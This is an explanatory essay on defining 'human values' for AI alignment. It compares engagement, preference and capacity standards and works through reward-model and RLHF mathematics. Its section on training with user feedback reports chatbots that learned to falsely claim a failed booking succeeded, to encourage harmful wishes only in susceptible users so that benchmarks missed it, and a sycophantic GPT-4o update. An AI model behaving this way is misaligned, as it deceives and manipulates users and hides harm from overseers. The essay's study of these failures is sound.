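# What Should Define "Human Values" in AI Alignment: Preferences, Human Capacities or Engagement

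## What a standard for "human values" has to do

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems act in accordance with human purposes and values. Much of the difficulty is in specifying the goal, because a machine pursues what its designers wrote down, and designers rarely write down everything they meant. Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* describes a programmer who wanted his Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, to stop bumping into furniture. He connected it to a neural network that rewarded speed and punished collisions of the front bumper. The Roomba learned to drive backward, because collisions at the back weren't punished.

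That programmer knew what he wanted, but people disagree about what goal an assistant should have when millions use it for advice, schoolwork and company. Developers commonly say that such a system should align with "human values", a phrase that *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls notoriously imprecise. Rousse (2025), in *Who Cares About Values?*, considers the whole notion an inadequate abstraction and proposes replacing it with care. There are three competing standards for defining the phrase: what people keep using, what they choose or say they want, and what they are able to do and think for themselves.

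Every week, a hypothetical student asks an AI assistant to write her essay. The assistant does so, and she is pleased and keeps coming back. When she compares a full essay with an outline and a set of questions for her to answer, she rates the full essay higher. We know nothing else about her, including whether she could write the essay unaided, whether her course forbids such help, and what she will think of the arrangement in a few years.

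### Standard and technique

Suppose the company behind the assistant trains it to earn the highest possible ratings from users like her, and the training works. The engineers have solved a technical problem, but better training cannot tell them whether the assistant ought to earn high ratings. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) divides alignment into a technical part and a normative part. The technical part is how to encode values or principles in a system so that it reliably does what it ought to do, and training on human ratings is one technique for this. The normative part is which values or principles to encode, and this is the question a standard answers.

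Gabriel doubts what he calls the "simple thesis", that the technique and the standard are independent, so engineers could perfect a technique now and load a standard into it later. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. That structure suits moral theories which also maximise a quantity, such as utilitarianism with its greatest total happiness. It suits rights rather badly, because a right forbids certain acts however much good they would add to the total. In everyday products, too, a company may settle on a standard only because its technique can use it, since clicks and ratings already reach the developer as numbers and a student's judgement does not.

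Inverse reinforcement learning still requires people to choose a standard, although some researchers have hoped that a clever enough technique would make that choice unnecessary. The system infers a reward function from the behaviour it observes instead of receiving one from its designers, but someone has to decide whose behaviour it observes. Gabriel asks whether the data should include the behaviour of sociopaths or fundamentalists. He also points out that people's choices can be mistaken, so no amount of data about what they do establishes what a system ought to do.

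### Gabriel's six targets

Gabriel lists six things a system could align with. The table paraphrases his definitions. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) asks what kind of information an alignment target should consist of, and the table's last column applies that question to the student.

| Target | The system does | Information in the student's case |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | what the person tells it to do | the words of her request |
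| Expressed intentions | what the person means it to do | what she has in mind: an essay on the set topic that she can hand in |
| Revealed preferences | what the person's behaviour shows she prefers | her weekly return with a new assignment |
| Informed preferences | what she would want if rational and informed | what she would ask for if she knew the effects of each kind of help |
| Interests or well-being | what is objectively best for her | what is good for her, whatever she asks for |
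| Values | what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it | the principles by which she or her society judges such help |

Gabriel arrives at each target by finding fault with the one before. A system that follows instructions can take them too literally. Researchers trained one system to maximise its score in the racing game CoastRunners, and it went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. A system that follows people's intentions avoids this problem, but a person can intend something foolish, misinformed or cruel. Revealed preferences can be observed in real time, and economists have studied them for decades, but Gabriel sees no clear reason to give them authority. People prefer things that harm them, sometimes out of ignorance or addiction. They have preferences about how others should live, and some of these are malicious. They also adapt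 to their circumstances. Someone with few opportunities may come to want very little, and a system that satisfies her wants then takes her deprivation as given.

A standard based on informed preferences corrects for errors of fact and reasoning. Somebody has to design the filter that makes these corrections, because no one can observe what a person would want under better conditions. The filter can also leave harmful goals in place. Gabriel follows the philosopher David Hume in holding that someone with full information and sound means-end reasoning could still have any goal, including self-destruction.

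An objective notion of interests deals with self-harm directly, but it does not settle conflicts between people, since theft may well be in the thief's interest. It also leaves open whether future generations and animals count. Values can take in all of these considerations, so Gabriel favours principles that combine the other targets, for instance by leaving users free to direct the system within limits that protect everyone's interests. Values are a vaguer target, however. Gabriel describes them, roughly, as facts about what is good or bad and what ought to be promoted, and *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* objects that such a definition is not easily turned into something a developer could collect and check. In practice, according to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), developers rely heavily on preferences and give users what their clicks suggest they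 want, although what people click on may not benefit them or reflect their values.

Gabriel's list varies what a system aligns *to*. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, add that researchers also disagree about *which thing* they are trying to align, and they find three aims under the one name:

- **Task reliability:** the system's measurable behaviour matches its developers' intentions.
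- **Social judiciousness:** the system, in the setting where people really use it, does not create or worsen undesirable trends in society.
- **Takeover avoidance:** a future and far more capable system does not pursue goals that lead it to escape human control.

Progress on one aim can be a setback for another. A recommender system that maximises clicks exactly as its designers wished achieves task reliability, but it fails at social judiciousness if it causes addiction or polarisation. Training a model to make fewer false statements helps with social judiciousness, but researchers who fear an AI takeover may object that it makes the system more competent before anyone has ensured that its goals are safe. The student's case concerns social judiciousness, for which Jha and colleagues describe the target of alignment only as "some external normative standard". Engagement, preferences and capacities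 are rival candidates for that standard.

### Three standards

Under the engagement standard, a system does well when people use it, meaning that they click, stay, send messages and come back. Product logs record all of this, so nobody has to ask the user anything. The standard is usually assumed, and hardly anyone defends it as an account of what matters in life. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that in many papers on recommender systems, the task is to show users the items they are most likely to engage with, on the assumption that users find these items most rewarding. For the student, the relevant fact is that she returns every week.

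A preference ranks one option above another. It may be revealed by a person's choices, stated by her, or idealised, meaning that she would have it if she were informed and reflective. The student states a preference when she rates the full essay above the outline, and developers who train models on such comparisons rely on stated preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use the name preferentism for the view behind the standard, which holds that preferences adequately represent human values and that alignment consists in satisfying them. They divide it into four theses. The first is that people's behaviour approximately maximises the satisfaction of their preferences. The second is that rational agents maximise expected utility, which is the value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probability. The third is that a system aligned with one person maximises the satisfaction of that person's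 preferences. The fourth is that a system aligned with many people maximises the satisfaction of their preferences in aggregate. These theses are a cluster rather than a single theory, so an objection to one need not refute the others.

The capacity standard gives priority to people's powers over their wants. A system is aligned under this standard when it preserves or strengthens people's faculties, such as remembering, judging, doubting and caring, and their capabilities, a term from the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum for real opportunities to do or be something. Someone who reasons well but has neither time nor books has the faculty without the capability. The closest item on Gabriel's list is interests, for which he cites research on human development in which welfare consists of the ability to exercise certain core capabilities. The example of the student using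 the assistant doesn't include enough information to apply the capacity standard. We would need to know what she can write and judge without the assistant, and whether that is changing.

### How the standards relate to theories of well-being

Most philosophers sort theories of what is ultimately good for a person into the three families Derek Parfit set out in 1984, though *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* disputes his scheme. Hedonist theories hold that the best life for someone is the happiest one. Desire theories hold that it is the one that best fulfils their desires. Objective list theories hold that certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people even apart from pleasure and desire. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), which applies these theories to AI, counts perfectionism as a fourth family. Perfectionism holds that to flourish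 is to exercise characteristic human capacities excellently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* treats it as one explanation of why things belong on an objective list, which is that they perfect human nature.

The preference standard pairs with desire theories of well-being, and the two share some history. Welfare economists turned to preferences because they could infer them from choices, whereas pleasure is inside people's heads and hard to compare between them. But desire theorists have since had to amend their view repeatedly. Parfit imagined a free and plentiful drug that gives no pleasure but causes a strong desire for itself every morning, and severe suffering if that desire goes unmet. If more satisfied desires always meant a better life, people would have reason to start taking it. Giving priority to desires about one's life as a whole avoids this result, but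 it doesn't resolve the case of a monk who has lived in a monastery since childhood and chooses to stay because he cannot picture anything else. Requiring full information resolves the monk's case, but not that of John Rawls's brilliant mathematician, who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. A company's record of what users chose this week corresponds at best to the crudest version of the theory.

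The capacity standard corresponds, again loosely, to perfectionism and to objective lists that include understanding or autonomy. Perfectionists value the *exercise* of human powers, while a capability is an opportunity that a person may never use. An objective list can also include goods that are not capacities, such as friendship. A hedonist could accept the capacity standard for AI systems for the practical reason that people with working judgement find more to enjoy, so accepting the standard does not commit anyone to a full theory of the good life.

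Engagement matches no theory of well-being. It is a behavioural proxy, which companies measure in the hope that it tracks something else. People do return to what they enjoy, which connects engagement to hedonism, but Parfit's addict returns to his drug every morning without enjoying it, and a usage log would record him as highly engaged. (The psychologist Martin Seligman lists "engagement" among the elements of well-being, but he means absorption in an activity.) A hedonist would care most about whether the student is pleased, which none of the three standards measures directly.

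### Four tests

**Does the standard give a verdict?** A developer needs to know whether writing the essay the student requested meets the standard or violates it, and he cannot tell from "act in accordance with human values." A list of approved answers would not help much either. Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) observe in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* that nobody can list all the uses and outputs of a general-purpose model, so a standard has to cover cases that no one foresaw. A standard can also fail by giving conflicting verdicts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues find it unclear what it means to align with a person's preferences once those preferences change, or conflict from one context to another.

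**Can anyone measure it?** Engagement is easy to count. Well-being can't be observed directly, although Gabriel notes that researchers can collect evidence about what makes lives go well. Behaviour is hard to interpret because many different reward functions would make the same behaviour optimal, a problem that the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell named degeneracy. The student's weekly return could reflect a taste for polished prose, a shortage of time or a fear of failing the course. Slow effects are even harder to measure. Laukkonen and colleagues warn that a model can satisfy every safety constraint and still do subtle harm over long use.

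**Can the system satisfy the standard by changing the person?** An assistant can raise its ratings by writing better essays, but its ratings could also rise because the student has come to depend on it or has stopped expecting anything better. Parfit's drug similarly creates a desire and then meets it. This can happen without any plan or malice, because training that rewards high ratings favours whatever raises them, including changes in the user. Of the four tests, this one probably matters most as systems improve because, as Gabriel notes, fully optimising even an almost correct proxy can be disastrous. The test picks out changes that raise the score without improving what the score was supposed to track, so it does not condemn the ways a good teacher changes her pupils.

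**Can people who disagree accept it?** Gabriel looks for fair principles that people could endorse on reflection despite their differences, rather than a true moral theory to build into machines. People hold reasonable but conflicting beliefs about value, so a developer who encodes one set imposes it on everyone else. He thinks that disagreement about well-being is relatively narrow, and that measures based on capabilities have found some support across cultures. Laukkonen and colleagues are more wary. They warn that a system with hidden normative beliefs can push users toward a limited set of values under a benevolent label, and they want users and communities to decide which goals it pursues. The student and her teacher may well disagree about the essay, but a standard passes if both could accept it as a way of settling the matter, even if one of them dislikes the result.

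## Engagement as a measure of what people value

Social media platforms relied on engagement long before chatbots did. A platform has far more posts than a user can read, so it has to choose which to show her. It logs what she does, trains a model to predict how she will respond to each new post, and puts the posts with the highest predictions at the top. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023) reports that in April 2023 Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement for a tweet, including whether the user would reply, retweet it, or linger on it for at least two minutes. The platform then logs her responses and uses them in its next predictions.

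A chatbot writes its replies instead of selecting them from existing content, so the developer has to bring engagement into the training. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta did this for its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was to increase the breadth and depth of engagement, measured from aggregate user behaviour. The team couldn't calculate from these aggregate measures how to adjust the model's weights, so it trained reward models as proxies. The main one learned from annotators, who compared two replies and picked the more engaging. Others learned from user logs, including one that predicts whether a user will continue the conversation within ten minutes of a reply. The team used its scores, along with predicted thumbs-ups, to select replies for further training. Each new version then went through a seven-day A/B test, which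 compared the behaviour of randomly chosen users of the new model with that of users of the old one. Seven of the eight versions that Meta released to the public this way increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

Even here, the annotators' rankings counted for more than the logs, because the team found logged behaviour too noisy to lead the training.

### The case for engagement

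Engagement data is cheap, and it covers everyone who uses the product, including people who would never answer a survey. The usual alternative is to pay annotators to rate replies according to guidelines. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, object that this assumes the annotators' judgements represent what users want. Millions of users have purposes that no guideline anticipates, and their behaviour reflects those purposes.

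The moral argument for using engagement is that a company that infers people's values from their behavior does not have to tell them what is good for them. Someone who watches chess videos for three hours may have excellent reasons, and a company that cuts her off because it thinks she should be reading substitutes its own taste for hers. She might also tell a survey that she prefers documentaries because she wishes that were true.

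The argument for engagement relies on revealed preference, the assumption that people's behavior reliably shows what they want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) examines when this assumption holds. The paper compares a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of chips, but cannot tell from this whether the guest wants more or hopes the host will move the bowl.

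### The impulsive and the reflective self

In their model, a user consumes items one after another and has two selves. The impulsive self reacts to the item in front of her, and if the item appeals to it, she goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise the reflective self gets to decide whether she stays or leaves. The reflective self also decides whether to open the platform in the first place, and it knows about the impulsive self's habits when it does so. Only the reflective self's gains count as the user's welfare. Four quantities describe the situation:

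- **v** is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- **W** is the value of whatever else she could have done in the time one item takes.
- **q** is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- **p** is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness".

A session has two phases. The user first consumes items that she wants, on average 1/(1 − q) of them, and gains v − W from each. Her interest then runs out, but impulse carries her through another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of these costs her W. This gives:

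expected items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose the reflective self would leave after a single item, so q is zero. Expected consumption is then 1/(1 − p), and expected welfare is v − W/(1 − p). She gets the value of one item but spends time on all of them. The table shows both quantities when an item is worth 12 and the alternative is worth 1.

| Moreishness (p) | Expected items | Expected welfare |
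|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2 |
| 11/12 | 12 | 0 |
| above 11/12 | 0, because she stays away | 0 |

Raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies consumption by five, but by the user's own judgement she gains nothing from the extra items and loses eight units of welfare. The platform sees only the middle column, where the numbers improve steadily until she suddenly quits. They peak exactly when the platform has become worthless to her.

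Better content also lengthens sessions, so a platform cannot tell from session length alone whether its content has become better or just harder to put down. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content differs from the most beneficial, the engaging content must be more moreish, hold the user's interest for longer while giving her less per item, or both. Their example of the second is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. An assistant that spreads a simple answer over five messages has the same fault, and neither case depends on the user lacking self-control. They also prove that if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value, maximising engagement comes close to maximising welfare.

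In this model, the failure occurs even though the platform's only goal is to make its users happy. This result assumes that what users want on reflection is what they really want. Someone who always regrets an idle evening may be too hard on herself, but the model excludes that possibility. It also keeps users' tastes fixed, so it leaves out habits that form through use.

Chatbots give people few reasons to stop. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) describes a cycle in which topics never run out and each validating reply encourages another message. In chat logs from people who had become caught up in delusions, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that conversations went on more than twice as long after messages expressing romantic interest as after other messages. This is a correlation, and the most absorbed users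 may both talk longest and express romantic interest most often.

### What Twitter users said about their feeds

In an audit published in PNAS Nexus in 2025, Milli and colleagues tested whether people want what an engagement algorithm picks for them. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States, who installed a browser extension. The extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had ranked for each person and hid them at first. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The table gives the effect of engagement ranking compared with the chronological feed, in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers about the chronological feed varied.

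| Outcome | Effect of engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Hostility toward the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about those opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

Overall, people preferred the tweets that the algorithm chose, but only very slightly, even though Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the platform. This result does not support the claim that engagement ranking shows people things they dislike. For political tweets, however, engagement and stated preference conflict. Under the two-selves model, people engage with these tweets on impulse. A defender of engagement could answer that people enjoy political fights more than they admit,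 and the audit cannot rule that out.

The researchers also re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets using that person's own answers. The new feed contained less anger and made readers happier. It was also less partisan and less hostile, but almost entirely because it showed fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility toward the reader's own side. Hostility toward the reader's opponents stayed about the same. A better selection may not have been possible, because there were only about twenty tweets to choose from and the engagement algorithm had picked half of them.

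The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The audit captured their feeds at one point in time, so it shows how they reacted to particular tweets, but not how years of engagement ranking affect people. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment that changed people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for up to three months and found no significant effect on how they felt about their political opponents.

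### Training chatbots on user feedback

A thumbs-up falls somewhere between engagement and preference. The user gives it deliberately but without comparing two options, and the company collects it from the product's logs with other usage data. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what could happen if developers trained chatbots on such signals. Their chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe. They simulated its users with language models, and in most settings the same Llama model supplied the users' ratings. They then trained the chatbot to produce more of what earned good ratings, and repeated the process over several rounds.

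Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In one setting, the chatbot tries to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails without the user seeing it. The user tends to give a bad rating if the chatbot admits the error, and the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In another, users talk to the chatbot as they would to a therapist about wanting to take drugs or commit theft, and the model learned to encourage them.

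Most real users might not reward such manipulation, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users open to it. The model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful wishes. It still gave everyone else sensible advice, so an average over all users would hardly show the harmful behaviour.

The usual safeguards helped only partly. When a second model filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but began to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Adding standard safety data to the training mix barely reduced the harm in the therapy setting, even though it improved the model's scores on public safety benchmarks.

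These users were simulated, and the researchers designed the settings so that harmful replies would earn good ratings. The models are also small and old by now, including the 27-billion-parameter model used to repeat the test. The experiments show that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it does so in real products.

Evidence from a real product came five months later, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model markedly more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them at the expense of accuracy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) admits that the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday, 27 April, and began restoring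 the previous version the next day.

During training, OpenAI scores a model's replies with several reward signals at once, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made sycophancy worse because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI calls its assessment an early one, so nobody outside the company can say how much the ratings contributed.

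The decision to release the update is stronger evidence against engagement as a standard. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company had no specific test for sycophancy, its other evaluations looked good, and the users in its A/B test seemed to like the new model. OpenAI sided with the users and later called this the wrong decision. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) investigated the episode for the New York Times. According to Slashdot's summary, *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns, but managers overruled it when the tests showed that users kept coming back. People returned to the model even though it was worse for them, so a test that counted returns could only favour its release.

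Undoing one update did not remove the cause. Outside experts told Fortune (2025) that the whole industry has this problem and that a real solution would require substantial changes to how companies develop and train models.

At Meta, Han and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment. They trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would receive a "Love" reaction, a heart that users attach to only about 0.1% of messages. They then trained three versions of a chatbot, varying only the weight given to this prediction, and tested them on live user traffic. A moderate weight increased Love reactions by 9.7%, and a heavy one by 28%. The chatbot's tone became bubblier. Users often leave a heart when they say goodbye, and with too much of this training the chatbot began ending its messages with "Bye! Sending Love!"

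Helpfulness scores fell as the weight on hearts increased, and safety scores fell in both versions that used hearts. This is partly because people rarely send a heart to a chatbot that refuses a request, even when it is right to refuse. Han and colleagues consider the moderate version a good compromise, but deciding how much helpfulness or safety a heart is worth requires some standard other than the number of hearts.

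### What developers say they optimise

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) rejects time spent and clicks, the cruder forms of engagement, as measures of success. OpenAI writes that it cares more about "whether you leave the product having done what you came for," and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. The company also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. However, OpenAI still measures engagement through return visits. It says in the same statement that it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because a return shows that ChatGPT was useful. The Decoder, summarising the New York Times investigation, reports that daily and weekly return rates had become the key measures of ChatGPT's success.

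The company still wanted to grow after that. In December 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" over competition and paused its advertising plans. Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’* quotes the head of ChatGPT as saying that his team was focused on growing the assistant and making it "more intuitive and personal." Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) relays a report that the company missed its goal of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025. This is consistent with the August statement, because a company can want more customers without training its model to bring them back. But it gives the people who decide which model to release a reason to look at return visits.

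Anthropic writes in its constitution for its Claude models that people should return to them because they get real value, not out of compulsion. But Meta's researchers name engagement as the objective of their social characters. They argue that a character for entertainment and company, unlike an assistant for mathematics or programming, has no correct answers to aim for. This is a fair point about measurement, but it does not show that a companion is better because people talk to it for longer.

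Outsiders can verify little of this because companies seldom publish which reward signals they use, how much weight each one carries, or which metrics they use to decide on a release. Meta's papers are unusually detailed, but even Han and colleagues redacted some of their figures. Auditors of Twitter could compare the ranked feed with a chronological one, but a chatbot has no such neutral version.

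Outsiders can examine the replies themselves. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) includes instructions for a language model that checks an assistant's messages for "engagement hooks", such as withholding information to create a cliffhanger, making the user feel guilty for having been away, or inviting her back when she has no particular task. Anyone with access to a chatbot could run a check like this. It would flag some harmless politeness, since "come back anytime" is on the list, and miss a chatbot that keeps people coming back through flattery alone. Behaviour aimed only at susceptible users is even harder to detect. When only 2% of the simulated users were open to manipulation, Williams and colleagues' model scored no worse on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity than before training. Checking it properly would have required conversations like those it was trained on, which only the developer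 has.

### Retention and regret

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the April episode to an excessive focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Many defenders of engagement would similarly argue that a click may be impulsive, but someone still using a product after six months has had time to think about it.

The two-selves model partly supports them. The reflective self decides whether to open the platform, so return visits carry information that session length does not. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms track both. If sessions get longer while fewer people come, the content is probably junk food. But a return visit only shows that the user expects to be no worse off than if she stayed away. In the table above, the user who consumes ten items still comes back, although she gets less than a fifth of the welfare she could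 have had.

Retention is also hard to train on, because the signal arrives weeks after the reply that may have caused it. Developers therefore look for a faster signal that correlates with it. Han and colleagues chose heart reactions partly for this reason. When the share of hearts among a new user's first-day reactions was ten percentage points higher, the user's odds of still being active in the second week were 8% higher. But that correlation held for a chatbot that had not yet been trained to collect hearts. A chatbot trained to collect them could do so by sending its love at the end of a message, which gives users no new reason to stay.

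Another repair is to ask people later whether they regret the time they spent. In the model, users consume p/(1 − p) more items than they wanted to, which is nine items out of ten when p is 0.9. A survey could therefore reveal moreishness that doesn't show in the logs. Surveys produce far less data than logs, however, and Kleinberg and colleagues warn against simply minimising regret, since a user who never opens the platform has none. They recommend using the answers to find out when engagement can be trusted. For example, if people report that longer sessions were better up to a point and worse after it, the content is probably valuable but hard to put down, and the platform should help them stop.

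This would be an improvement, but it gives up engagement as the standard. Once a company lets people's later judgement overrule their behaviour, it is measuring their preferences and using engagement as an easily measured proxy wherever the two agree. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) goes further and trains a well-being chatbot on a combination of long-term outcomes that counts both signs of therapeutic progress and the user's relationship with the chatbot, so that retention alone earns no reward. According to its ethics statement, the same method would work just as well for plain engagement.

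### The student's essay

By the engagement standard, the assistant serves the student well, because she comes back every week. It also passes OpenAI's stricter test, because she leaves with the essay she came for and probably spends only a few minutes getting it. There is no sign of a problem under the two-selves model either. Nothing suggests that she asks on impulse, and she would likely say she was pleased if surveyed at the end of term.

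Now suppose that her own writing gets worse because she has stopped practising. In the model, this lowers W, the value of what she could do without the assistant, so each visit looks better by comparison. She therefore has more reason to return, and the assistant's score goes up although the essays have not improved. An assistant that taught her to write the essays herself would lose her weekly visits by the end of term, and the company would count that as a failure.

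## Preferences as a measure of what people value

A user who compares two replies and picks one gives the developer information that usage logs lack, because she saw both options and judged between them. In August 2026, Ahmed and colleagues still described training on such preferences as the dominant technical paradigm in alignment and traced it to revealed preference theory in economics. Because a comparison contains no numbers, it must be converted into a numerical score that a machine can maximise.

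### How choices become a number

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences meet four conditions acts as if she were maximising expected utility. The conditions cover gambles as well as certain outcomes:

- Completeness: she can rank any two options, or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
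- Continuity: her preferences change smoothly as the probabilities change.
- Independence: her preference between A and B stays the same if both come with an equal chance of some third outcome.

Gambles make the strength of a preference measurable. Suppose the full essay has a utility of 1 for the student and no help has a utility of 0. If she is indifferent between an outline for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of the essay and no help otherwise, the outline has a utility of 0.6. Like degrees Celsius, this scale has an arbitrary zero and unit, so her 0.6 cannot be compared with anyone else's. The theorem also does not establish whether she is right to want the essay.

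Real people are less consistent than this, and the same student might pick the outline on another day. Researchers who infer preferences from choices therefore usually assume that people choose noisily. Under the most common rule, the probability of a choice c grows exponentially with its expected utility:

P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If the essay's utility exceeds the outline's by 0.85, she picks the essay half the time when β is 0, 70% of the time when β is 1, and almost 99% of the time when β is 5. Her choices determine only the product of β and the difference in utility, so a careful person with a mild preference can pick the essay as often as a careless person with a strong one.

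The Bradley–Terry model applies this rule to comparisons of two replies. It sets β to 1 and calls the utilities rewards, written r:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

The reward gap is then the natural logarithm of the odds in favour of A. If 70% of raters prefer the full essay to the outline, the gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

Developers can't calculate every gap this way, because possible prompts are endless and few raters see the same pair, so they train a reward model to score any reply. For each comparison, the training penalises the model by −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the rater's actual choice. With a gap of 0 between the essay and the outline, the average penalty is 0.69. With a gap of 0.85 it falls to 0.61, and with a gap of 3 it rises to 0.95, because the model then gives a very low probability to the choice that 30% of the raters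 made. Training therefore pushes the gap toward the value that matches how the raters split.

### Training an assistant on the scores

The developer next trains the assistant to write replies that score well. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Because a reward model can give high scores to odd replies unlike any it was trained on, he also subtracts a penalty for departing from the original model. The penalty has a weight, λ, and the best policy under this objective has a simple form:

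new probability ∝ original probability × exp(reward / λ)

Suppose the original model wrote the full essay half the time and the outline the other half. If λ is 0.5, the reward gap of 0.85 multiplies the odds of the full essay by exp(0.85/0.5), or about 5.4, so the trained assistant writes it about 84% of the time. The table shows the results for other values of λ and other starting points, with raters still split 70 to 30.

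| Penalty weight (λ) | Original model: 10% full essays | Original model: 50% | Original model: 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% | 60% | 93% |
| 1 | 21% | 70% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 84% | 98% |
| No penalty | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The assistant reproduces the raters' split only if the penalty has a weight of 1 and the assistant started out evenly split. At a weight of 0.5, the minority's 30% shrinks to 16%. Without a penalty, it disappears. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that the same would happen with a 51 to 49 split, and calls the near-total loss of minority preferences "preference collapse". According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), this is worst for groups that are underrepresented in the data.

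A heavy penalty also preserves tendencies of the original model that the raters didn't choose. In the left-hand column, the assistant still mostly writes outlines even though 70% of raters want the essay. Xiao and colleagues stress that this bias remains even if the reward model represents the raters perfectly. The bias is probably common, because when they sampled pairs of replies from Llama-2-7B, a small Meta model, the original model often gave one reply a much higher probability than the other, perhaps because longer replies are less probable.

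Their fix replaces the penalty with a bonus for variety, which provably makes the assistant match the reward model's split. In tests on two small models, a version of it reduced the mismatch by 29% and 41%. Matching the split is useful when someone wants to know what the public thinks. For a request like the student's, however, it means that people who want an outline get a full essay 70% of the time, so it would be better to find out whether the student wants an outline or an essay.

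Some developers skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on comparisons, a method called direct preference optimisation. It uses the same kind of data and has the same optimum, so these problems remain.

### The case for preferences

Preferences have a stronger claim than clicks to define what is good for a person. The philosopher Peter Railton held that what is good for a person must connect in some way with what she would find compelling, at least if she were rational and aware. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) cites this as a reason to accept a desire theory of well-being. For example, a life full of knowledge and achievement does not seem good for a person who would not find it compelling.

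A company that uses preferences to measure what people value, like one that uses engagement, does not have to rank ways of life. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) criticizes the preference approach but grants that this restraint protects pluralism. The restraint matters more for AI than it did for economics, because a few companies now answer questions for a large part of the world, and their views about the good life would spread with their products.

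The student may have excellent reasons for her ranking. She could be a nurse who has to pass one compulsory philosophy course, or be looking after a sick parent this term. Unlike the developer, she knows her circumstances, so anyone who wants to override her ranking has to explain why they are in a better position to judge.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Stuart Russell proposes three principles to address the worry that a machine might be too sure of what people want. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. Researchers formalise this as an assistance game, in which a person and a machine share one reward function but only the person knows it.

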